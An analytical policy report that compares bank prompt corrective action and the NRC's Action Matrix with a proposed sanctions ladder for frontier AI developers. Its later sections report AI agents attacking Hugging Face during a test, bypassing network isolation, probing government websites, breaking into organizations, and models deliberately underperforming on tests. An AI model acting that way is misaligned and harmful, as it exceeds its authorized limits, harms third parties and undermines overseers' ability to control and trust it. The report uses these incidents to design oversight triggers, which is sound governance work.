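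The inspectors general were less critical of the supervisors than of the law. Supervisors had generally taken the required steps and had closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly. The inspectors general thought this had limited forbearance and helped stop seriously troubled banks from gambling in the hope of recovering, as savings institutions had done in the 1980s. But 291 of the 489 banks (60%) failed, compared with 47% in GAO's figures. The inspectors general seem to have counted failures over a longer period. They concluded that few options remain by the time a bank is weak enough to trigger the mandatory steps.

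They also found that losses as a share of assets were higher than in the 1980s and early 1990s, before PCA existed. This is the most damaging statistic in either review, although FDIC officials called the comparison premature because the final losses would not be known for five to ten years. The two crises also differed in severity. All four supervisors told GAO that Congress had not designed PCA for an economic decline as steep as the one in 2007 and 2008.

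Supervisors found PCA useful in closing banks. State officials can face strong pressure to keep a local bank open, and the law gave them the authority to resist and a procedure to follow. The 90-day deadline also gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank's loans, which FDIC officials believed led to higher bids. Industry groups warned that new investors may stay away from a bank that could soon close, and that in a recession the rules force banks to rebuild capital when it is hardest to raise.

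### Why capital is a late signal

A bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which may be long after the borrower got into trouble. A hypothetical bank has $1 billion in assets and $80 million in capital. Property developers who owe it $100 million stop paying. The bank expects to recover $90 million, so it records a $10 million loss. Its leverage ratio is still about 7%, well above the 5% needed for the top category. A year after the developers stopped paying, the bank sells their unfinished buildings for $50 million and records a further $40 million loss. Its capital drops to $30 million and its leverage ratio to about 3.2%, which makes it undercapitalized.

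Managers have reasons to put off recording such losses, and during a crash asset values can fall too quickly for quarterly reports to capture. The inspectors general found both problems in the crisis.

GAO tested whether other figures would have given an earlier warning. It took five ratios that researchers had already used in the 1990s to predict bank failures:

- capital as a share of assets;
- net income as a share of assets;
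- overdue and other nonperforming loans, plus repossessed property, as a share of assets;
- securities, which a bank can usually sell quickly, as a share of liabilities;
- certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more, an expensive and unstable source of funds, as a share of liabilities.

It added an index of its own that measured how heavily a bank's loans were concentrated in a few sectors of the economy.

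Bad loans were the clearest warning sign. At the start of 2006, they made up 0.7% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.5% at healthy ones. By the end of 2007, before all but three of the failures, the figures were 3.2% and 1.0%. In GAO's model, an average bank had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. Raising its bad loans by one standard deviation, a measure of how much banks differ, increased that chance to 7.8%. The same increase in loan concentration raised it to 3.7%, while the same increase in securities reduced it to 2.3%.

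The model also flagged many of the banks that PCA had missed. Using data from early 2008, it gave banks that later failed without becoming undercapitalized an average failure risk of about 20% over the next year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. Most of the ratios came from older research, so GAO had not chosen them to fit this crisis. That defence is weaker for the concentration index, which GAO developed after commercial property had brought down many banks. GAO argued that the index measures concentration in any sector and would therefore remain useful when the next crisis began somewhere else.

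An earlier trigger would also catch more banks that do not need help. Between 2006 and September 2010, 295 of roughly 8,500 insured banks failed. If a new trigger had flagged 80% of those and 5% of the others, supervisors would have had to act against 236 banks that went on to fail and about 410 that did not. The percentages are invented, but the same problem arises whenever failures are rare. Some of the 410 would have deserved the attention. Others would have faced restrictions and raised capital unnecessarily, and healthy banks might have turned down sound loans to avoid the trigger.

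### What supervisors knew before they acted

Better signals help only if supervisors respond to them, and in the crisis many supervisors already had the information. GAO checked 252 banks that failed between the start of 2008 and September 2010. More than four in five had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failing. The typical bank failed 631 days after joining the list.

Examiners' ratings had also shown problems. Examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall score. Of 292 failed banks, 76% had received a 3 in at least one of the six areas. But the overall score often stayed at a satisfactory 2 and then went straight to 4. About two-thirds of the failed banks skipped an overall 3, the score at which supervisors normally begin informal enforcement.

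Sanctions came even later. GAO used inspectors general's reviews to date the first enforcement action, other than PCA, against each of 136 failed banks. Of the 60 that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no such action until the 180 days before failure, and 28% faced none until the last 90. Supervisors acted sooner as the crisis went on, and these figures fell to 22% and 8% for later failures.

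The Federal Reserve told GAO that it did not consider its enforcement inconsistent, and the FDIC pointed to the many actions it had taken. The inspectors general's samples give the agencies some support. Regulators had taken formal enforcement action against 86% of the undercapitalized banks, in most cases before they became undercapitalized, and against 96% of the other problem banks. But many of those actions came after a bank's finances had begun to decline. The inspectors general found that supervisors, as in the 1980s, had difficulty restraining a bank while its risky business was profitable.

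Supervisors acted more reliably when the law set a capital threshold and a deadline than when it left the timing to them. Mandatory steps came late because capital ratios were slow to fall. Supervisors were also late to take discretionary steps, even though examiners had often documented the problem a year or more earlier.

### Two banks that never reached the first step

Silicon Valley Bank in California and Signature Bank in New York failed within two days of each other in March 2023. They had assets of about $209 billion and $110 billion, respectively. The FDIC estimated soon afterwards that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's would cost it $2.5 billion.

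Neither bank was short of capital by the usual measures. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a common equity tier 1 ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for groups of its size. Signature's ratio was 10%. The minimum for a well capitalized bank is 6.5%, so PCA placed no significant limits on Signature, and Silicon Valley Bank appeared even stronger.

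Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were weak in their funding. They grew by 198% and 134% between 2019 and 2021, compared with 33% for the median bank in a group of 19 peers. Both relied heavily on deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, whose owners have reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. It had not sold them, so most of the loss did not appear in its capital ratios. Signature lost deposits when the market for digital assets turned volatile in 2022.

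Examiners had found many of these faults. The table shows the formal findings that the Federal Reserve issued to Silicon Valley Bank.

| Findings issued | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters requiring attention | 10 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Matters requiring immediate attention | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Findings of either kind on liquidity or risk management | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

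In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of deposits and in its plans for raising cash in an emergency. A later Federal Reserve review found that the bank had failed its own tests and had no workable plan to obtain cash under stress. Officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many open findings as the average bank in its supervisory group.

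The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco lowered the bank's rating in June 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal. Officials told GAO that they began an informal enforcement action in July. Informal actions are not public and carry no penalties. This one was still unfinished when the bank failed eight months later.

The FDIC was slower with Signature. In 2018 it told the bank to improve its stress tests and its plan for a cash shortage, and those recommendations were still unresolved when the bank failed. In 2019 it lowered the bank's liquidity rating from 2 to 3 and made 18 more recommendations on liquidity. It took its first enforcement action the day before the bank closed.

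GAO checked 16 Federal Reserve findings on Silicon Valley Bank and found that examiners had clearly explained in all of them what the bank had to correct. The difficulty was deciding when to impose a sanction. Federal Reserve procedures listed ten factors for examiners to weigh, including the number and seriousness of open findings, but set no limit on how many findings a bank could have open or how long it could leave them uncorrected.

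Officials defended this approach because it let examiners adapt to each bank and to new kinds of risk. GAO countered with a report from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, which argued that fixed rules should set a minimum and that judgment should add to them. What happened at the two banks supports that argument, because examiners had full discretion to act sooner and did not use it in time.

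A second GAO report titled *Bank Supervision*, published in November 2024, found that the Federal Reserve had no regulation or enforceable guidelines on corporate governance and risk management under section 39, which may have contributed to its delay with Silicon Valley Bank. The OCC did better. GAO found that it generally followed its own procedures for moving from a finding to a sanction, which included recording disagreements between examiners and their managers.

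### The case for other triggers, and who has acted on it

GAO has argued since 1991 that supervisors should have to respond to unsafe practices before those practices reduce a bank's capital. Its 2011 report recommended that supervisors consider triggers for such early action and bring proposed changes to Congress. GAO had surveyed researchers, supervisors and industry experts, and 23 of the 29 who answered wanted to change prompt corrective action. Their most popular options were to make the capital thresholds depend more on a bank's risks, to raise all the thresholds, and to add a trigger based on something other than capital.

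Supervisors formed a working group but decided not to ask Congress for noncapital triggers. The FDIC thought these triggers carried a greater risk of unintended consequences. In the 1990s, supervisors had tried to add loan concentration to the capital rules but could not find a reliable way to measure it.

After the 2023 failures, FDIC officials told GAO that noncapital triggers would help banks avoid similar mistakes and would cost little to introduce, but warned that the measures that mattered in one crisis might not matter in the next. In GAO's own 2011 model, for example, the best predictor was bad loans, which were not the main problem at Silicon Valley Bank. The model also treated a large holding of securities as a sign of safety, because a bank can sell them to raise cash, but such securities were a major source of Silicon Valley Bank's losses.

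This does not rule out noncapital triggers, but it favours some kinds over others. A trigger based on a particular financial ratio can go out of date. One based on how long a bank has left a serious finding uncorrected would have worked for Signature, whatever the finding was about. Examiners would still have to identify the problem, as they did at Signature, but the next step would not be left to their discretion.

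The FDIC moved partway towards such a rule in August 2023. Its examiners must now consider an enforcement action when a serious finding is repeated or remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and they must justify in writing any recommendation not to take one. Under the 2023 requirement, they would have had to consider action against Signature as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to go further and require escalation.

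In March 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider making noncapital triggers compulsory, for example by adding them to PCA. It also asked the Federal Reserve to write clearer procedures with measurable criteria, and the Federal Reserve agreed. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026 Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their procedures. They had trained examiners in 2025 to write more effective findings, although GAO had already judged the findings on Silicon Valley Bank to be clear.

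The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set early remediation standards for large bank holding companies, based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never completed it.

The OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule on unsafe practices departs from GAO's advice by focusing on material financial harm. At both banks that failed in 2023, examiners' early warnings were about internal tests, plans and risk management, and they came while the capital ratios still looked strong.

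### What failure rates leave out

Banks are already in financial trouble when they enter PCA, so the failure of about half of them does not show that PCA didn't help. Measuring its effect would require comparing them with the same banks under looser supervision, which nobody can observe.

Comparing losses among failed banks can also understate PCA's benefits, because it leaves out the banks that PCA saved. Suppose ten weak banks of equal size would all fail without PCA, five with losses of 12% of assets and five with losses of 30%, for an average of 21%. If PCA saves the five with smaller losses and reduces losses at the others to 28%, total losses fall by a third, but the average loss per failed bank rises from 21% to 28%. This effect could explain part of the rise in loss rates since the 1980s. It also limits GAO's comparison between banks that failed with and without PCA, since neither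 group includes a bank that PCA saved.

That comparison has other problems. Only 25 banks failed without PCA, and they tended to be larger and may have had more capital but less ready cash. Supervisors said many of the early failures had run out of cash suddenly. GAO adjusted for some of these differences, but with so few cases it could easily have missed a modest benefit from PCA.

The FDIC and Federal Reserve also objected that the 2011 report's timing had shaped its results, because in a severe recession even a bank with a good plan may find no investors. GAO replied that PCA matters most in a crisis. Both points are fair. PCA did not prevent heavy losses when many banks weakened at once, but its results in the crisis are a poor guide to how well it would work on one badly run bank in a healthy economy. The 15 cases without losses in GAO's 2007 review are better evidence on that question,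 though there are very few of them.

PCA's largest effect may be on healthy banks, where it is hardest to measure. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the mandatory sanctions. If so, PCA prevents some failures at banks that never become undercapitalized, and studies of troubled banks don't include those cases. A researcher could compare banks just above a threshold with similar banks just below it. That would test the effect of the sanctions themselves but not deterrence, because banks on both sides of the threshold know about the sanctions. The results could also be misleading if some banks reported more capital than they had, as Southern Pacific did.

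Almost all of this evidence comes from small banks. In GAO's crisis data, the typical bank that failed after going through PCA had assets of $263 million. GAO left out 13 institutions that stayed open with other government help, some of them because their failure might have damaged the whole financial system. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to get assistance or extra time. PCA's record therefore offers little evidence that supervisors would impose its harshest steps on a very large firm, as an AI backstop with only a few major developers would require them to do.

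## What could trigger a step against an AI developer

AI safety has no single agreed number equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that a bank's accounts have to balance, which gives an auditor something to check, but that no such constraint applies to a model's capabilities. The supervisor of an AI backstop would therefore need triggers other than a ratio. GAO has long wanted such triggers for banks too.

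Four kinds of evidence could serve.

| Trigger | Who measures it | How fast it moves | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed procedural duty, such as an overdue audit | The supervisor | The day after the deadline | File on time, but with little in the document |
| Auditor's finding | An outside auditor, whom the developer usually pays | Up to a year, if audits are annual | Hire a lenient auditor, or promise little and keep the promise |
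| Reported incident | Usually the developer, sometimes the victim | Hours to weeks after discovery | Avoid looking, delay reaching a conclusion, or read the definition narrowly |
| Evaluation score | The developer, hired testers or a government institute | Days to months, depending on the test | Train the model for the test, or choose favourable conditions |

A missed deadline is the closest of these triggers to a capital ratio, because the supervisor can easily verify it and the developer can hardly dispute it. Banking law already treats a late capital restoration plan as a trigger. But a developer can file every document on time and still run a dangerous model, so missed deadlines alone could justify only the mildest steps.

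### What state laws would supply

Three states require, or soon will require, developers to produce some of this evidence. California's law took effect in January 2026. Illinois's takes effect on January 1, 2027 and is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

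The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

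An adverse audit would make a clear trigger, but the Act lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer could avoid an adverse finding by writing an undemanding framework, or by weakening its framework later and publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. To prevent this, the backstop's conditions could include minimum standards that the auditor would also check.

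The laws also require incident reports. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Illinois gives it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A speaker quoted by WAND, an Illinois television station, said Illinois's provisions closely mirrored New York's.

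The definition of an incident is narrow. Illinois lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage;
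- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this.

Under these laws, if a model broke into another company's computers and did $5 million of damage but injured nobody, the incident would probably not be reportable unless the model had also deceived its developer. If only reportable incidents could trigger a step, the backstop would often act only after a disaster, much as PCA acts only after a bank's capital has fallen.

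Outsiders could not check this trigger the way they can check a bank's ratios. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that state lawmakers receive, according to CalMatters (2025). Illinois also exempts incident reports. Both states will publish only anonymized summaries, California from 2027 and Illinois from 2029. A federal backstop supervisor could still receive the reports, because the California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets officials pass them to the federal government, and so does the Illinois statute.

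Large developers in both states must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In California, the summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, 2025). These summaries would help a supervisor spot problems before a model's release, although the developers write them themselves.

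Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The backstop's conditions could be written to meet that test, so that a developer would report each incident only once. The state's penalties would add little to the backstop's escalating sanctions. They are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and the attorney general has to sue to collect them. The hypothetical developer with revenue of $60 billion a year takes in $3 million in less than half an hour.

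### Mehta's three measures

Mehta, of MATS Research in Berkeley, tries to supply the missing numbers. Mehta bases the scheme on Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis. It covers AI systems that developers use internally and would begin as a voluntary pilot. A government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures. Three measures would then determine how strictly a developer had to control each model. The paper does not discuss insurance.

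The first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, on a similar scale, based on how many users and other systems it could affect.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

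CRTH = sum of (hours × independence weight × access weight)

An hour of testing counts for more if the tester is independent of the developer and can examine the model's internals. A tester with full access has an access weight of 1, while one who can only send the model ordinary requests has a weight of 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) rates a model from 0 to 1 on a standard set of hostile prompts and long tasks. It reflects how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and avoids misusing its tools. Mehta lists these components but gives no formula for combining them.

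Mehta applies all three to an invented Model X, which about 400 researchers use inside a large AI company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Mehta's best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so Mehta gives each estimate a range and uses the upper ends, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts Model X in the strictest tier.

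This rule penalizes secrecy, which is useful when a supervisor depends on what a developer chooses to reveal. Even full disclosure about the tools might not bring Model X below the threshold. With autonomy fixed at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, its ECAR would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

Three groups have tested Model X for a total of 1,680 hours, but only 588 of those count.

| Testers | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Weighted hours |
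|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

Models in the strictest tier need at least 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. Model X falls short on both, with an ARS of 0.62. The company must restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit is complete. It must also commission an independent evaluation, and it may not give the model more users or tools. The weights and thresholds are illustrative.

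The company could still game the weights. It is 412 weighted hours short, and it could make these up with about 1,370 more hours from its own team, without any new outside scrutiny. An outside contractor would need about 840 hours, and the government institute only 412 if the company gave it full access, so the formula does at least reward openness. Mehta suggests that a pilot should also discount tests that repeat earlier work.

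ECAR also depends on other companies, which is a more serious problem for a sanction. If a competitor released a model with twice the reach of today's leader, Model X's reach score would halve. Its ECAR would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave the strictest tier, although nothing about it had changed. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry, which makes sense for tracking risk across many companies. A backstop ladder would need fixed scales, because a developer should not escape a sanction when its rivals become more dangerous.

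Mehta's advice on timing would transfer more easily. Controls would normally depend on what Mehta calls a trailing measure, a developer's record over weeks to a few quarters, so a developer could not escape them by looking good on a single day. Sharp cutoffs are easier to game because a developer can hold a model just below them or conceal its progress. But a trailing measure responds slowly to sudden danger, so some events would tighten controls immediately, such as a model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold announced in advance. On a sanctions ladder, one serious event could therefore move a developer up at once, but moving back down would take a sustained good record.

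Mehta expects developers to game the measures, as banks have gamed their own risk models. The Basel rules limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Mehta proposes similar protections: standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. Mehta also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance, since they can look rigorous even when the estimates behind them are poor.

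Two gaps would remain for a backstop to fill. First, Mehta assumes that the major developers comply and leaves non-compliance for later work. Second, Model X's high ECAR does not break any rule. Like a low capital ratio, it describes a firm's condition, so it could trigger a sanction for breach only if the backstop's conditions required developers to stay within a limit.

### Unstable evaluation scores

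Test scores were also unstable in 2026, which is a problem for any trigger based on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR got three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

METR had already revised its method in March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. Suppose a backstop had set a limit of 10 hours. A developer whose model measured 12 hours in February would have faced a sanction, but a 20% correction in March would have lowered the figure to 9.6 hours and put the developer back under the limit. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the method was least dependable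 for the most capable models.

A test score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a reasoning test with the foundation's standard software. On the same day it scored 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI. Bank regulations define exactly what counts as capital, and a backstop would have to define its test conditions just as precisely.

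METR's time horizon and the ARC test also measure capability rather than safety. Building a more capable model is not a breach, although the developer may then need stronger safeguards.

Models can distort scores without help from their developers. Mehta cites research showing that some models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI agents in July and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how their test was scored.

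A worrying test score is still a good reason for a supervisor to investigate or impose a discretionary step. But only events that someone can date and verify should trigger mandatory steps, at least until the tests become more stable.

### The nuclear regulator's Action Matrix

American nuclear regulation shows how to turn findings that require judgment into fixed steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a ladder called the Action Matrix since 2000. The current version appears in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual. Its inputs are inspectors' findings and performance figures each plant reports quarterly. Each input has a colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The colours determine the plant's column in the matrix.

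| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Only green inputs, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2. Regulatory Response | Any other white input | An extra inspection of the causes and corrections |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One yellow input | A broader inspection, and a review of whether safety culture contributed |
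| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | More than one yellow input, or one red | The deepest inspection, an outside review of safety culture, a letter of commitments and a meeting with the commissioners |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC is no longer reasonably sure that the operator can protect the public | An order to shut down |

Inspectors and their managers use much more judgment in choosing a colour than in choosing a response. The NRC (2017) described its actions as following directly from the thresholds. An operator may appeal a colour, but the finding counts during the appeal, and it counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it, even if the NRC settled the colour months later. A plant stays in its column until inspectors confirm that the operator has dealt with the causes, whereas a bank can leave a PCA category when its ratios recover.

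Arkansas Nuclear One shows how slowly the upper steps can work. The NRC moved the plant into Column 4 on March 4, 2015 because of significant performance problems. The letter recording the fixes its owner, Entergy, had promised came 15 months later, on June 17, 2016, according to NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2018). Inspectors were still checking whether Entergy had kept those promises in December 2017. In June 2018 the plant's two reactors and Pilgrim in Massachusetts were the only three reactors in Column 4, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Entergy Making Ops Fixes at Pilgrim Plant Even as Shutdown Looms* (2018). An Entergy executive later told Arkansas Business that Arkansas Nuclear One had returned to Column 1 that summer.

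The plant therefore spent more than three years in the worst column that allows a reactor to operate. That may have been long enough to correct deep problems in how the plant was run, and the NRC's manual says real improvement usually takes more than several quarters. But the Action Matrix has nothing like PCA's 90-day deadline for closing a critically undercapitalized bank, and an AI developer might release several new models in three years.

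The lower steps can uncover problems that routine inspections miss. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, describes an Arizona plant whose owner dismissed early warnings as isolated events and statistical flukes. When the plant entered Column 2, extra inspections found more problems. As the plant fell into Columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced the plant's senior management.

The NRC can depart from the matrix, but its top staff official has to approve each departure and tell the commissioners. The NRC counted 23 departures between 2000 and 2015. In February 2015, for example, it placed the Monticello plant in Column 2 instead of Column 4. This is forbearance, but it leaves a record, as does a bank supervisor's written decision to delay a closure.

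In May 2026 the NRC stopped moving plants out of Column 1 for white findings that the operator had identified itself. Yellow and red findings still count, whoever discovers them. A backstop could use the same distinction to avoid discouraging developers from reporting their own problems. But its supervisor would have to build equivalents of the NRC's plant-based inspectors and its written procedure for rating each finding.

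### Four illustrative categories of breach

The categories below are invented and do not come from any existing law or proposal. They combine PCA's deadlines with the Action Matrix's treatment of findings, and they are based on events rather than test scores. Any one of them is enough to trigger a step against the developer.

| Category | Triggers | Who would usually know first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Late | A required report, audit or assessment is up to 30 days late | The supervisor |
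| 2. Uncorrected | A required document is more than 30 days late; a serious audit finding remains open for 90 days; or a model acts outside its authorized limits without getting into anyone else's systems | The supervisor, the auditor or the developer |
| 3. Serious | A model gets into another organization's systems without permission; a serious audit finding remains open for 180 days; or a second category 2 incident occurs within 12 months | The developer, the auditor or the victim |
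| 4. Critical | A second break-in occurs within 12 months; the developer conceals a category 3 breach or reports it falsely; or it cannot show that it has regained control within 7 days of discovering a break-in | The developer, the victim or an employee |

After an incident, a developer would enter a category once it knew enough to reasonably believe that a breach had occurred. Illinois uses the same standard to start its 72-hour deadline. The developer would stay in the category until an independent inspector confirmed that it had corrected the causes. A category 2 incident would not count towards a repeat if the developer found and reported it promptly.

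Incidents with the same underlying cause would count as one. The NRC has a similar rule against counting both a performance figure and an inspection finding when they have the same cause.

Category 3 is deliberately broader than the states' definition of a critical safety incident because it includes break-ins that injure nobody. Concealment would be the hardest trigger to detect, though Illinois's protections for employees who report dangers to officials would help.

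### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents caused several incidents in the summer of 2026. The table's first column combines dates from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Fortune and the Press Trust of India. The last column applies the invented categories.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Nobody had yet linked the attack to OpenAI | None yet |
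| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was responsible | None yet |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them | OpenAI | 3 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports | The public | 3 |
| September 20 | An agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped the run | OpenAI | 3 |
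| By September 25 | OpenAI disclosed the September 20 incident and said its agents had also probed US government websites | The public | 3, or 4 if any agent got in |

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The escalating sanctions would have started on July 20, at least a week after the attack. Without better monitoring, they could not have started earlier, because OpenAI first had to recognize that its own agents were responsible. A developer with weak monitoring would take longer to recognize this and would face sanctions later. To address this, the sanctions category could take effect when a competent developer should have known that its agents were responsible. The rules could also let victims report directly to the supervisor, since Hugging Face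 disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified the source. Illinois already plans a channel for reports from the public.

State law might not have helped. Only California's was in force, and its 15-day reporting deadline, counted from July 20, would have expired on August 4. Illinois's 72-hour deadline, had its law been in force, would have expired on July 23. No account of the attack mentions deaths or injuries, and the damage probably did not come near $1 billion, so the attack would have had to count as deception by a model. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' conduct fitted that clause and whether the test was designed to provoke it. Any report OpenAI filed in California would be confidential.

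OpenAI published its full account 37 days after it identified its agents. A supervisor who waited for that account would have acted more than a month late, so the mandatory steps in category 3 should depend only on whether a break-in occurred. The supervisor could consider the number of agents and their apparent motives later, when choosing discretionary steps.

The chatbot incident in September would have belonged in category 2, because press accounts do not describe the agent entering anyone else's systems. OpenAI would have stayed in category 3, assuming no independent inspector had yet confirmed its corrections. The incidents involving government websites are harder to classify. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that agents had probed the sites over the summer. Probing alone is a category 2 incident,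 but a single successful entry with a different cause from the July attack would have put OpenAI in category 4. A backstop would therefore need a precise definition of unauthorized access and logs that an inspector could check.

Anthropic's incidents in the same period are harder to classify. On July 30 the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during incorrectly configured tests, some dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Three break-ins would normally put Anthropic in category 4, a worse result than OpenAI's for its much larger attack. If the same configuration error caused all three, they would count as one incident and Anthropic would be in category 3. But Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, which would move Anthropic to category 4 unless it also had the same cause. A developer in this position would have a strong incentive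 to argue that all its incidents had a single cause, so the inspector, not the developer, would have to decide whether they did.

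## Premium surcharges and higher retentions

A developer that enters one of the four breach categories keeps its public cover, so the supervisor has to make the breach costly in some other way. It can charge more for the cover (a premium surcharge) or make the developer bear more of any loss before the cover pays (a higher retention). The developer pays a surcharge whether or not there is an accident, but a higher retention costs it money only after one.

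### What banks pay for deposit insurance

For almost 60 years the FDIC charged every bank the same insurance rate, however risky it was. The 1991 Act that created PCA also required the FDIC to base its rates on risk. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry et al., 2020) describes the system that began in 1993. The FDIC sorted banks into three groups by capital, using PCA's thresholds, and divided each group into three by examiners' ratings. Each of the nine resulting groups had its own annual rate in basis points, or cents per $100 of deposits.

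Banks in the safest cell paid 23 basis points and banks in the riskiest paid 31, or $2.3 million and $3.1 million a year on $1 billion of deposits. Using data from 1985 to 2000, the FDIC found that 0.77% of banks in the safest cell failed within five years, compared with 28.84% in the riskiest. The riskiest banks were about 37 times as likely to fail but paid only about a third more.

The FDIC had to rebuild its fund after the failures of the 1980s, and most of the money had to come from banks in the lowest-risk category because most banks were in it. The FDIC also worried that a large charge would hurt banks that were already weak.

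Once the fund had recovered, a 1996 law stopped the FDIC from charging premiums to strong, well-rated banks while the fund equaled at least 1.25% of insured deposits. About 95% of banks then paid no premium until the end of 2006. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks had $262 billion in insured deposits and had never paid a premium.

The other 5% still paid, and for some of them the premium was in effect a surcharge for bad management. A bank with ample capital paid nothing if examiners rated it 1 or 2, 3 basis points if they rated it 3, and 17 basis points if they rated it 4 or 5. At the highest of these rates, a bank with $1 billion of deposits paid $1.7 million a year.

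Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again from 2007.

| Period | Safest banks (basis points) | Riskiest banks (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 23 | 31 |
| 1996–2006 | 0 | 27 |
| 2007–2008 | 5 to 7 | 43 |
| 2026, established banks with under $10 billion in assets | 5 | 32 |
| The same banks under a June 2026 proposal | 3 | 30 |

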